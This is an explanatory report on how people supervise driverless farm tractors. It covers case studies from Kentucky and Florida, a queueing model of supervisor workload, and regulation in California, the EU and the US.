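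Five tractors working around the clock provide 840 tractor-hours a week, but an operator must be on duty for all 168 hours of the week, which takes at least four people working 42 hours each. The labour saving therefore depends on how many tractors one person can supervise, including at night. U.S. Sugar expects better accuracy, higher production and greater reliability, but Power Progress gives no figures on how often the tractors need the operator's help or what has gone wrong.

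OutRun, from AGCO's brand PTx, is a kit that farmers can move from one tractor to another. Murphy (2026) reports in *PTx Expands Autonomous Farming Tech with New OutRun Tillage Updates* that AGCO first sold it for grain carts and added tillage in 2026. According to PTx's *Autonomous Retrofit Kit*, the farmer drives once around the field to record its boundary, checks the boundary and the planned path, and then starts the work. The supervisor has live video in all directions and can respond to alerts "from anywhere in the world", but she needs a colleague near the field for any alert she can't settle by phone.

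More people share authority over the grain cart. Every combine operator in the field can call the nearest cart, and so can truck drivers who have the app. PTx does not explain whose call takes priority. A person still has to unload the cart into the truck.

PTx also gives no rate of alerts or faults. AGCO's *OutRun™* (2026) announces that the tillage version won an engineering prize. Judges award the prize to products they expect to have a large effect on productivity, efficiency or safety, and it does not certify that the tractor stopped for every obstacle in a test.

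### A planting season in Kentucky

Quint Pottinger's farm near New Haven, Kentucky, is the best documented of the three cases because several reporters asked him about his daily work. He sold two 40-foot planters and two large tractors, and bought a small tractor, a 20-foot planter and a Sabanto kit that makes the tractor driverless. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) presents him as the first in the country. No-Till Farmer's *Autonomy Takes the Wheel*, citing the state's agriculture department, more cautiously calls him the first in Kentucky and says he joined fewer than 50 farms nationwide.

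On a planting day in spring 2026, Pottinger sent a text message at about 5:30 a.m. to wake the tractor's computer. By six he had checked the cameras and started the tractor, which planted until around midnight. *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) describes his plan for the season, which also included visits to the tractor. Whoever came to work from that direction would check the planter in the morning and add seed and fuel. Pottinger would check at noon, the person closest to the tractor would check in the evening, and Pottinger would check again from home at about 11 p.m. When an alert came, he could correct the fault remotely, let the tractor continue if the fault was minor, or send it to a fixed place for inspection.

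In KET's *Driverless Tractor Helps Kentucky Farmer Boost Efficiency*, Pottinger explains that at the end of one block of land, the tractor sends him front, rear and side views and requests his approval to cross to the next. After crossing, it requests approval again before it starts planting. If he is asleep, the tractor presumably waits. He could lose several hours of planting, but the tractor won't make a crossing that nobody has checked.

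He has less control over faults that cause no alert. Before the season he had hoped to check the planter only every six hours. At first he looked at it every five minutes, but he then came to trust the text alerts. Sabanto recommends checking every four hours. At 2.8 mph, the speed he used in one field, a 20-foot planter covers about 6.8 acres an hour. A fault that the sensors missed could spoil half an acre between five-minute checks, 27 acres in four hours and 41 acres in six. His trust may have been justified, but none of the articles reports how many faults he or his employees found that the alerts had missed.

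Several things did go wrong or work badly:

- In thick green rye, the planter did not reach the right depth at 3.5 mph. Slowing to 2.8 mph solved this and added an hour and a half to the field.
- The tractor can't reverse, so people have to plant the corners, according to AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter*.
- If somebody stops the tractor and drives it by hand, they have to return it to the exact spot where it stopped before it can resume.
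- During the first season, in autumn 2025, the team dealt with seed, fuel and maintenance as each need arose, which wasted time. They later set a limit of acres for each run so that one visit could cover all three.

Having to return to the same spot adds a little work to every manual takeover. This could affect safety, because a tired employee may leave the tractor where it is when he ought to move it.

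Reports also differ on how long the tractor ran. No-Till Farmer reports up to 20 hours and an average of 100 acres a day, while AgWeb reports 12 hours. Pottinger told KET that he planted 840 acres of corn in ten and a half days, or 80 acres a day, which would take between 11 and 12 hours at Miller's figure of 7 acres an hour. Twenty hours was probably the longest day, and the usual day was no longer than many drivers work at harvest. Unlike those drivers, Pottinger could do other things while the tractor ran. Precision Farming Dealer's *Best of the Web* (2026) quotes him as saying he started the tractor and watched it plant during a meeting.

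### How many tractors one person can supervise

The supervisor's workload depends on how often the tractors ask for help and how long each request takes:

minutes of work an hour = number of tractors × requests per tractor per hour × minutes per request

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six tractors each send the supervisor 1.5 requests an hour, and each request takes her five minutes. Her workload is 6 × 1.5 × 5 = 45 minutes of every hour. That leaves her 15 minutes free, but if requests arrive at random, she is already busy when three out of four come in, and those tractors have to wait.

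A standard formula for queues gives the average wait when requests arrive at random and all take equally long:

wait = s × u ÷ [2 × (1 − u)]

where s is the time per request and u is the share of the hour for which the supervisor is busy. For six tractors, u is 0.75 and the wait is 5 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 7.5 minutes.

| Tractors | Work per hour | Average wait before she starts on a request |
|---|---|---|
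| 2 | 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 6 | 45 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 7 | 52.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 8 | 60 minutes | Grows without limit |

The formula overstates the wait for a small fleet, because a tractor that is already waiting can't send another request. With eight tractors, the queue would stop growing once most of them were standing still. But the wait still grows faster than the workload. Going from four tractors to six increases the supervisor's work by half and roughly triples the wait. A farm that bought a sixth tractor might find that the fleet did the work of only four or five.

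Requests also tend to arrive at the same time. Dust, rain or a satellite outage can stop all six tractors within a minute, and the last then waits 25 minutes for attention. If a request needs a visit to the field, a supervisor who drives out for 40 minutes leaves requests from the other five tractors unanswered unless somebody replaces her. A supervisor with a queue of stopped tractors also has a strong reason to approve each restart after only a glance at the picture.

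Having separate reviewers clear false alarms, as Deere did, therefore helps more than giving the supervisor a better screen. If reviewers handled two of every three requests, her workload would fall from 45 minutes to 15. But she would no longer see most of the stops and might not notice that one corner of a field causes nearly all of them.

Too few requests for help cause the opposite problem. If each of U.S. Sugar's five tractors sent one request every ten hours, the operator would get one every two hours on average, perhaps in the middle of the night. Bainbridge's doubts about people's ability to watch for rare events apply to that operator at least as much as to a tractor driver, who can feel the machine move.

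### An experiment with spoken alerts

A supervisor who is doing something else needs an alert that she can understand without looking up. Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, tested what such an alert should sound like. Thirteen people from a university each solved word-search puzzles while supervising five simulated robots of the small kind that drives between crop rows.

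The robots stopped 15 times in each run because they had hit the crop row, met an obstacle they could drive around, or got stuck so badly that somebody had to go to the field. The participant named the robot to fix, learned what was wrong, and spoke the matching command ("reverse and retry", "navigate around" or "sending human"). Everyone completed four runs of about eight minutes in random order. In one run, the information appeared only on a screen, while in the others participants heard coded sounds (a siren for the red robot, a violin for the purple one), short phrases such as "Error at red", or full sentences.

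| Alert | Easy to diagnose and fix errors (1–7) | Overwhelming (1–7) | Puzzle words found per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 3.85 | 4.62 | 1.44 |
| Coded sounds | 5.54 | 2.62 | 1.49 |
| Short phrases | 6.54 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
| Full sentences | 5.85 | 3.00 | 1.56 |

Participants clearly preferred short phrases. Full sentences annoyed them because they had to wait for the end before the system accepted an answer, and when they spoke too early they had to repeat themselves. Short phrases scored significantly better than the other two kinds of sound on every survey question.

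The results for productivity are much weaker. Participants found the most words when using short phrases, but the differences among the four conditions were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.78). The introduction nevertheless lists improved productivity as something the study demonstrates. The experiment did not show a benefit, though it could have missed a real one, since it had 13 participants and a speech recogniser that sometimes got their words wrong.

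The study also tested alerts under an unusual workload. Fifteen stops in eight minutes is about 22 an hour for each robot, fifteen times the rate in the example with six tractors. Each stop took only a few words to resolve, because every fault had one correct answer and the system always identified the fault correctly. As Kamboj and colleagues acknowledge, software could easily have chosen the command itself. A farm supervisor's hardest task is to notice when the machine has misidentified a problem, and a pleasant voice might make her less inclined to check. The study supports using short phrases for alerts, ideally after testing them with farmers in a noisy cab.

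### Writing down where the machine may work

Before starting a driverless tractor, the supervisor needs to know whether it can cope with that day's field. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain, which may limit the area, weather, time of day and kind of road. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent for farm machines. Two of its four authors work for a subsidiary of CLAAS.

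They argue that the road version is insufficient because a farm machine drives while it plants, tills or harvests, and each job has its own limits. In Pottinger's field of green rye, for example, the tractor could drive well at 3.5 mph, but the planter could not place the seed deep enough, so a description that covered only driving would have allowed the work.

The proposal has three parts. The first is a structured format for listing the conditions, so that a manufacturer and a buyer interpret them the same way. The second is a seven-layer model for describing situations. Six layers come from a German method for testing automated cars and cover the road, fixed structures, temporary changes, moving objects, the weather and digital information. The seventh adds the farm work. The third is a repeated check in which engineers derive situations from the model, compare them with the listed conditions,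 and correct any gaps or contradictions.

Any such list also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. Suppose a manufacturer permits slopes of up to 12%, wheat stubble, and work by day or night, but leaves out fog. Under a restrictive reading, everything unlisted is forbidden, so the supervisor may not start the tractor in fog, whereas under a permissive reading she may. The road-vehicle standard that Felske and colleagues borrow from offers both readings, and it makes the manufacturer responsible for defining the conditions and the operator responsible for staying within them. The restrictive reading is safer for a driverless machine because it also rules out dangerous conditions that nobody thought to list.

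A written domain helps the supervisor most before work starts, when she can walk the field or check the forecast. Once the tractor is working, it has to measure the conditions itself, and it can measure a slope more easily than it can detect that the soil ahead has become too soft. Felske and colleagues demonstrate their framework on constructed examples, so it is still unknown whether farmers would read such a list and whether it would prevent mistakes in the field.

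### When the connection drops

Remote authority depends on a radio link. John Deere's *Autonomy Ready* explains that the company's tractors need a cellular connection to send information to the farmer's app, and that Deere offers an extra device for places without coverage. When the link fails, the supervisor can no longer see pictures from the tractor or stop it remotely, so the tractor also needs an onboard emergency stop and its own obstacle detection.

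On Pottinger's tractor, the cellular network normally carries both the messages to his phone and the corrections for satellite guidance. A single outage could leave him unable to see the tractor and make its steering less accurate at the same time. He uses Starlink, a satellite internet service, as a backup. Miller does not describe what the tractor does if both fail. Craig Rupp of Sabanto says in the *Precision Agriculture Digital Digest* (2025) that signal dropouts and tree cover made navigation harder than it sounds and that the company had to build in fail-safes. This is the manufacturer's own assurance, and Rupp doesn't specify what the fail-safes do.

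An industry report by the technology company Hexagon calls for machines that process information on board and keep operating safely when the connection is interrupted, according to FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds*. "Operating safely" can mean continuing to work or stopping, and the right choice depends on what the tractor has lost:

- If it no longer knows its position accurately enough, it should stop, because it may leave the field.
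- If its cameras fail, it should stop, because nobody else is looking for obstacles.
- If it has lost only the supervisor, it can reasonably continue for a short time, since its own sensors still protect people nearby.

The third case needs a time limit. At 3.5 mph, a tractor travels 188 m in two minutes, which is tolerable for a brief gap in coverage. In half an hour it travels 2.8 km and plants about four acres that nobody can check. The designer also has to decide where it stops. Automated road vehicles must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" when they can't continue, which for a tractor usually means standing still. Stopping is a poor choice on a track that other vehicles use, so a tractor should not set off between fields unless its link is working.

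The supervisor's screen should show how old the latest picture is. A frozen image of an empty field looks the same as a live one, so she may approve a restart based on a picture that is ten minutes old.

### What is known about accidents

Miller, No-Till Farmer, AgWeb and KET report no injury or collision on Pottinger's farm, and Power Progress reports none at U.S. Sugar. This is weak evidence of safety, since the articles are mainly about costs and labour. One farm's season is also too short to reveal rare accidents. At 7 acres an hour, Pottinger's 840 acres of corn took about 120 hours. Even if no accident happened in that time, the accident rate could be as high as one every 40 hours, the upper limit at 95% confidence under a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of hours).

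Larger fleets could supply better evidence quickly. If U.S. Sugar's five tractors really do run all week, they work as many hours in one day as Pottinger's did planting all his corn. A useful record would list the hours worked, the stops, the share that were false alarms, and every contact with a person, animal or object. Deere's stop reports already contain part of this, but they list only what made the tractor stop. To measure how often the cameras miss a person, somebody has to put dummies in the field, including some half hidden in a crop and some in dust, and count how many the tractor doesn't stop for.

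## California's rule that an operator be at the controls

California farmers can't freely run driverless tractors as Quint Pottinger does in Kentucky, because the state's workplace safety code requires an operator at the controls of a self-propelled farm machine while it moves. Federal rules have no such requirement. Manufacturers and farm groups have tried to change California's rule since 2018, against strong opposition from labour groups. A seven-member state Standards Board writes the code, and the state's Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA) enforces it and can exempt an employer from part of it.

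### What the rule requires

Section 3441(b) of Title 8 requires all self-propelled farm equipment, "when under its own power and in motion", to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". The operator may ride somewhere other than the normal seat if the controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping are conveniently close. That position also needs steering controls if the machine travels faster than 2 mph or requires more steering than the ground or a furrow provides. Seedling planters and similar machines that travel at 2 mph or less need only a control at the operator's work station that stops the machine immediately.

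The operator may leave the machine only if a furrow guides it and four conditions hold:

- He has a good view of the machine's path and of any employees in the immediate vicinity.
- The brake, the throttle and any steering controls extend to within easy reach of his station.
- He is no more than 10 feet from these controls and doesn't have to climb over or onto anything to use them.
- The machine travels at no more than 2 mph.

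Most adults walk faster than 2 mph, so this operator can catch up with the machine and stop it. A supervisor at home with a phone might get a good view through cameras, but she can't meet the 10-foot limit.

Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, dates the first version of the rule to about 1960 and its present opening sentence to 1977. The Board reviewed the rule in 1985 and kept it. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes the rule's purpose as preventing rollovers and "jump-off practices", presumably drivers climbing down from moving tractors. Requiring the operator to stay at the controls directly addresses jumping off, but it protects less well against rollovers, because a driver who fails to steer clear of a steep bank can be crushed by the tractor. Growers can therefore cite rollover prevention, one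 of the rule's original purposes, as an argument against it.

### The manufacturers' petition

The Association of Equipment Manufacturers, which represents more than 1,000 firms, filed petition 571 in November 2018. It asked the Board to allow driverless machines whenever the operator followed the manufacturer's instructions and guidance, which would in effect have let each manufacturer decide where the human had to be.

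Cal/OSHA asked the association for eight kinds of information, including a sample of such instructions and data on injuries. According to Berg (2019), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, the association supplied none of it, explaining that the data did not exist and that no machine yet complied with ISO 18497, the international design standard for highly automated farm machines. Stavros Vougioukas, who develops automated farm machines at the University of California, Davis, told Cal/OSHA that the sensors might not prevent an injury if a worker fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. He thought a human still had to ride along to intervene, and said that avoiding workers on foot "is not a solved problem".

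The same evaluation contains evidence against relying on a driver. Cal/OSHA staff visited a mushroom farm in Watsonville that was testing a proximity alarm after a fatal 2018 accident involving a large vehicle and a worker on foot. All of the farm's vehicles had drivers. The alarm warns both the driver and the worker when the vehicle and worker get too close, which is useful because a driver at the controls may not have seen the worker.

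The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's draft *Proposed Petition Decision (Petition File No. 571)* would have set up an advisory committee, but the Board denied the petition outright on 16 May 2019. The adopted *Petition File No. 571 Decision* (2019) still lists the eight topics that the committee should discuss.

### Monarch's trial

Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up founded in 2018, built a narrow electric tractor for vineyards that could work with or without a driver. In August 2021, after 19 months of preparation, Cal/OSHA granted the company a temporary experimental variance (an exemption for a trial) that covered three tractors at two vineyards for up to five years.

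In the first stage, which had to last at least 500 hours and at least a year, a trained operator stayed on the tractor. In the second, the tractor could run with no one aboard for another 500 hours, while an operator on site had a video feed and a control to stop it remotely. The tractor could travel at no more than 3.1 mph, and Cal/OSHA specified how it had to respond to people on foot.

| Distance from a person | What the tractor had to do |
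|---|---|
| 16 to 33 feet, in the direction of travel | Give a warning by light and sound |
| 7 to 16 feet, in any direction | Brake |
| 7 feet | Have come to a full stop |

If the tractor did not brake at 16 feet, the remote operator had to stop it. At 3.1 mph, it would reach a person standing in its path in three and a half seconds. An alert at 33 feet would have given the operator almost four more seconds to prepare, so the operator was a reasonable backup if the tractor detected a person but failed to brake. The operator was a poor backup if the cameras missed the person, because no alert would come and the conditions otherwise required only two checks of the video an hour.

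After an emergency stop, Monarch's remote operator had to speak to someone at the tractor before it moved again. This made restarting safer than on Deere's early driverless tractors, where reviewers judged from pictures whether the tractor could restart.

Workers on foot could also stop the tractor with buttons on both sides and at the rear. But the tractor should stop 7 feet from any worker it detects, so a worker needs the buttons mainly when detection fails. She then has to walk up to a moving tractor to press one. The conditions did not require a button at the front, where she would be in the most danger.

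In return, workers on foot took on part of the driver's job of keeping people and the tractor apart. They had to wear high-visibility vests and complete training, and they could not lie down in the field or wear headphones except for work.

### Petition 596

Monarch filed petition 596 in December 2021, before the second stage had begun. It asked the Board to allow tractors without an operator on board under these conditions:

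- The manufacturer certifies that it followed appropriate safety procedures and completed two stages like those of the trial, without a close call or an injury.
- Signs visible from 50 feet mark every entrance and exit of the site.
- The tractor can detect people and obstacles and stay within its working area.
- It has emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear.
- It stops before anyone comes within 7 feet.

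The proposal was looser than the variance. It left out the speed limit, the vests and the spoken check before a restart. It mentioned a remote operator only for the second 500 hours, so the proposed wording did not require anyone to supervise the tractor after that.

Monarch's main evidence was 590 hours of autonomous operation with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg considered this too little to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human at the controls. Under the statistical rule applied earlier to Pottinger's planting, 590 hours without an injury are compatible with a rate as high as one injury every 197 hours. Cal/OSHA had also let Monarch count 500 hours from before the variance towards the first stage, which required an operator on board. If the 590 hours include those 500, the tractors had run for at most 90 hours with nobody on them.

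The detections come to about 69 an hour, but they include only people whom the system found, not those it overlooked.

Cal/OSHA staff found a more serious problem when they visited a test field on 17 February 2022. Somebody had removed the workers from it. Berg concluded that this defeated the purpose of the trial, which was to examine whether the tractor could avoid workers. The trial's conditions may have encouraged the removal, because Monarch could move to the next stage only if there were no close calls, and keeping people away was the surest way to prevent them.

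Even in a field full of workers, counting injuries could not have shown whether driverless tractors were as safe as tractors with drivers. If tractors with drivers injured someone on foot once every 100,000 hours (an invented figure), a driverless tractor would need to run 300,000 hours without an injury to show that it was no worse. Three tractors each working 2,000 hours a year would take 50 years to reach that total. Cal/OSHA could have learned more, and much sooner, from a test with dummies.

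### The refusal of June 2022

Cal/OSHA considered a driverless tractor a clear violation of the existing rule, but the Board's own staff disagreed. Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, pointed out that the subsection does not specify whether someone monitoring a tractor from a laptop or phone is "at the vehicular controls", since probably nobody in the 1970s imagined controls away from the tractor. He recommended an advisory committee.

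The Board sided with Cal/OSHA and denied the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Proposed Petition Decision (Petition File No. 596)* gives as reasons that the rule was not ambiguous and that changing it before the trial had finished would be premature.

Several members also objected that Monarch had left farmworker unions and labour advocates out of the trial. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point", said David Thomas, the chairman and a labour representative, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. The objection is practical as well as political, because Monarch itself recorded the close calls that could hold up its progress, and workers are the people most likely to notice one that it missed. Cal/OSHA had the right to interview workers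 privately, but that is a weaker safeguard than involving them in designing the test.

### Empty fields and the 2024 memo

Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles in an August 2024 memo to the Board, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban*. Driverless machines could work only if no workers were in the zone of danger, which in practice meant empty fields. Cal/OSHA also proposed limits that Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* called unrealistic, noting that commercial models travel at 8 to 12 mph and that farms in other states use machines that far exceed those limits.

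An empty field had spoiled Monarch's trial, and it was now the condition for working without a driver. The two positions are consistent, because a test in an empty field is relevant to little besides work in an empty field. But someone still has to make sure that the field is empty and stays empty, and that person now has the most important safety task on the site.

The memo also did not change the code. Section 3441(b) has no exception for empty fields, and in 2022 Cal/OSHA considered employers in violation if they had neither an operator at the controls nor a variance. A grower who relies on the memo therefore depends on Cal/OSHA keeping its newer interpretation.

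### The advisory committee and its four options

In November 2024 the Board, under a new chairman, Joseph Alioto, told its staff to set up the advisory committee it had previously refused. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists the committee's tasks as planning data collection, identifying issues and recommending a way forward. Growers, manufacturers, unions, academics and regulators took part. They met online in March 2025 and in person on 8 and 9 May. The May agenda, in the Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), included autonomous equipment for applying pesticides. A field demonstration in Salinas followed that summer.

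The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors, in California or abroad, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. The Board's staff then set out four options.

| Option | Where the human would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only light, low-powered, slow machines around people | No driver on these machines | Excludes most ordinary tractors |
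| Require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing | On or near the machine while it is new | Small firms may not afford a long test period |
| Have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses | Depends on the approval | Cal/OSHA already has a backlog |
| Make no new rule | At the controls, except under a variance or in an empty field | Keeps the present uncertainty |

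The second option loosely follows California's rules for driverless cars. Under the latest version, manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial use, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. The rules now also cover heavy trucks. California therefore has a regular procedure for allowing driverless trucks on public roads, but it allows driverless tractors among vineyard workers only through case-by-case variances.

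Farm groups criticized the report as too restrictive. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the present rule "an absurd situation", because similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. He wanted the Board to allow any machine that met international standards. Michael Miiller, of the winegrape growers' association, asked for an interim period when machines could operate while the state collected data.

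But the industry did not agree on an alternative. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, a company that applied for its own variance in January 2025, preferred making better use of existing exemptions to writing a new rule. The investor Connie Bowen warned that relying on variances would tie up Cal/OSHA's staff, and that start-ups that raise money every 18 months could not wait a year or more for permits; Monarch's variance had taken 19 months.

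Alioto promised to consult further and not to decide quickly. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* lists the committee's last meeting as August 2025 and gives no date for another. *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County's vineyards?* (Coryell, 2026) reported at the end of August 2026 that the code still required a person to direct vineyard machines that fight disease with ultraviolet lamps instead of spray. No amendment appears to have followed by October.

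Monarch, the company behind the trial that was supposed to inform the decision, closed in April 2026 and sold its technology to Caterpillar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry* (2026). A vineyard owner said his tractors had veered off straight paths and damaged vines, and a dealer who had paid more than $770,000 for ten tractors alleged in a lawsuit that they could not operate autonomously. One customer's account and an untested claim don't show that anybody was hurt, but they make it harder to treat 590 hours without an injury as typical of the product. No final report on the trial seems to have appeared.

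### Taking people away from the machine

Growers and manufacturers argue that taking the driver off a tractor removes the risk of the driver being crushed or poisoned. This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on trial data. Kernazitskas agreed that removing the worker is the most effective protection against noise, heat and chemicals, because it eliminates the exposure. He named mowing and spraying as jobs in which the operator is typically the only person present.

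The argument about rollovers is sound for the same reason, but Monarch's trial added little evidence for it. The tractor had a sensor that warned of dangerous slopes and shut the machine down before it tipped. Cal/OSHA barred driverless work on the sloped parts of one of the two vineyards, so the trial could not test the sensor there. Monarch also told the Board that tractor accidents cause about a third of farm deaths, but that figure does not separate drivers from people on the ground, who are not protected by removing the driver.

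The growers' case is therefore strongest for work with no one else nearby, which is already tolerated without a driver under the 2024 memo. It is weaker for harvesting lettuce and broccoli or laying irrigation lines, where removing the driver protects that person but may endanger the several people walking beside the tractor.

### Keeping someone who can stop it

For other people near the machine, the driver is the person who can hear a shout and brake when the sensors fail. This is the labour side's best argument, and Vougioukas's doubts about a fainting worker support it. Monarch's count of detections does not refute it.

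But Cal/OSHA never measured how well drivers perform this task either. It demanded safety equal to a human operator's but gave no accident rate for human operators, and the death that led to the mushroom farm's alarm shows that drivers also fail to avoid people. Rob Carrion, who represented Operating Engineers Local 3 on the committee, wanted more information on accidents and near misses. The Board could require reports of both without having Cal/OSHA approve every machine, which would meet part of labour's demand and avoid the growers' main objection to the third option.

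The present rule usefully keeps a person within reach of the brake on each moving machine, who can take over as well as stop it, and can get down and look before restarting. It also prevents one person from supervising five tractors, which removes most of the labour saving. The rule does not ensure that the operator pays attention. Subsection (b) requires an operator who walks beside a furrow-guided machine to have a good view of the path and of nearby employees, but it does not mention the view of an operator who rides. A driver asleep under automatic steering complies with the wording, while an alert operator at the edge of the field with a remote stop does not. Drivers in a simulator missed faults even when they were fresh and expected them, so workers on foot have reason to want detection and automatic braking on tractors with drivers too.

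## European machinery law and American spray-drone rules

California's rule specifies where the operator of a farm machine must be. The European Union's new machinery regulation and the American rules for spray drones deal more with what the person must be able to do. The European regulation gives the supervisor of a driverless machine a short list of commands, while American aviation law gives a pilot final authority over the whole flight. A proposed American rule for drones that fly out of sight would be much closer to the European approach.

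### What a European supervisor can see and command

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before selling a machine. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. A supervisor watches the machine through a "supervisory function", a device that sends her information and alerts and accepts a few commands. The regulation defines this surveillance as "non permanent", so she doesn't have to watch the screen constantly.

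The device must show her completely and accurately how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert her to current or imminent situations that are dangerous or unforeseen and need her intervention. She can give three commands: stop, start, and move to a safe position and state. The device may accept them only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working.

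Taken literally, this condition applies to stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor whose camera had failed could not stop the machine remotely. That result is very unlikely to be intended, because the general requirements give stop controls priority over start controls and forbid anything that impedes a stop. A sensible manufacturer would block only the other two commands.

The list doesn't include changing the speed or the working depth, which Deere lets American farmers do by phone. A European manufacturer that wanted to offer this would probably have to provide it as remote control, which has its own requirements and makes the person using it a "driver" under the regulation. For sprayers, an operator must be able to control, monitor and immediately stop the application of pesticide "from the operating positions", but the regulation doesn't define an operating position, so it is unclear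 whether a supervisor's desk counts as one.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration, which addresses Bainbridge's warning, at least in its wording. A system that was safe only if somebody watched a video feed all night would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

### Safety functions that the supervisor cannot cancel

The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor has given it an order. If she presses start while a child is standing in front of the machine, it must still protect the child. She can therefore stop the machine, but she can't override its protective devices to make it move.

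The manufacturer can protect people with a guarded enclosure, with sensors that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or with both, depending on the risk assessment. A square 20-hectare field would need about 1.8 km of barrier, so most manufacturers of field machines will presumably choose sensors.

The German occupational safety commission KAN, which brings together employers, employees, governments and accident insurers, considers the assistance systems now on the market insufficient for detecting people around driverless farm machinery. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) points out that the public can generally walk onto farmland, so the machine must reliably detect children and people with impaired abilities as well as trained workers. KAN wants manufacturers to test detection with dummies of adults and children in everyday clothes,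 standing, kneeling and lying down. Detection was much easier in Monarch's California trial, where workers had to wear high-visibility vests and could not lie down in the field.

Despite its objection, KAN expects driverless machines to reduce exposure to dust, heat and pesticides, as well as accidents from people climbing on and off machines. It attributes at least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machines to this climbing. CEMA (2025), the European manufacturers' association, also cites labour shortages, climate pressures and the demand for food as arguments in favour. These are good reasons to develop the machines, but only detection tests can settle KAN's objection.

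Manufacturers can base their designs on ISO 18497:2024, the international standard for partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machinery. Its four parts cover design principles, obstacle protection, the zones where a machine may work autonomously, and verification methods. Unlike ISO 10975, the standard for automatic steering, it includes machines without a driver on board. It also covers the information manufacturers should give users. However, it addresses only some of the European requirements, so following it doesn't prove that a machine meets them all.

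The regulation could also improve the poor accident data that hampered California's advisory committee. Machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must be able to record their safety-related decisions, and the records must be kept for a year. But the records serve only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. Researchers studying how often robots fail to detect people would have no right to see them.

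### Tractors, public roads and dates

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive. Dealers may keep selling machines that reached the market under the directive before that date. The new supervisory function is therefore not yet compulsory for any farm machine in late 2026.

It will not be compulsory for most driverless tractors in 2027 either, because the machinery regulation excludes tractors covered by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 167/2013* (2013), which governs the approval of farm and forestry vehicles. According to EUR-Lex's *Safe agricultural and forestry vehicles*, that law has categories for wheeled tractors, tracked tractors, trailers and towed equipment. The law defines a tractor as a vehicle built mainly for its pulling power, with a design speed of at least 6 km/h. A self-propelled sprayer or a slow weeding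 robot therefore comes under the machinery regulation, but a driverless version of an ordinary tractor generally does not.

The machinery regulation does cover machinery mounted on a tractor. A driverless tractor and its mounted sprayer may therefore fall under different laws, although a bystander is exposed to both machines at once. KAN wants the safety system to treat them as a unit. The tractor would have to recognise the implement, monitor it, and remain stationary if the combination were unsafe.

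Legislators are unlikely to close this gap soon. CEMA's *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released* summarises a study of the tractor law. The study recommended no action on operator presence control when the driver leaves the driving position, and found it too early to set road requirements for autonomous tractors. According to Parltrack, a separate approval law covers self-propelled machinery that travels on public roads, with or without a driver. Each country can also make its own rules to protect people who use machines, provided these do not lead to modifications that conflict with the regulation. A government could presumably use this power to require a person at the edge of the field.

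### How far the AI Act's duty of human oversight reaches

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The person in charge must be able to stop the system and disregard or override its output. To decide when to intervene, she must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

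Until July 2026, high-risk AI in machinery was due to come directly under these requirements, so manufacturers would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the machinery regulation for a camera system that detects people. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 14 is not among them.

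The duty is supposed to return through machinery law. The European Commission must add requirements there that reflect the AI Act's, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, the supervisor of a field robot will have the three commands and the alerts, but not the AI Act's explicit protection against automation bias.

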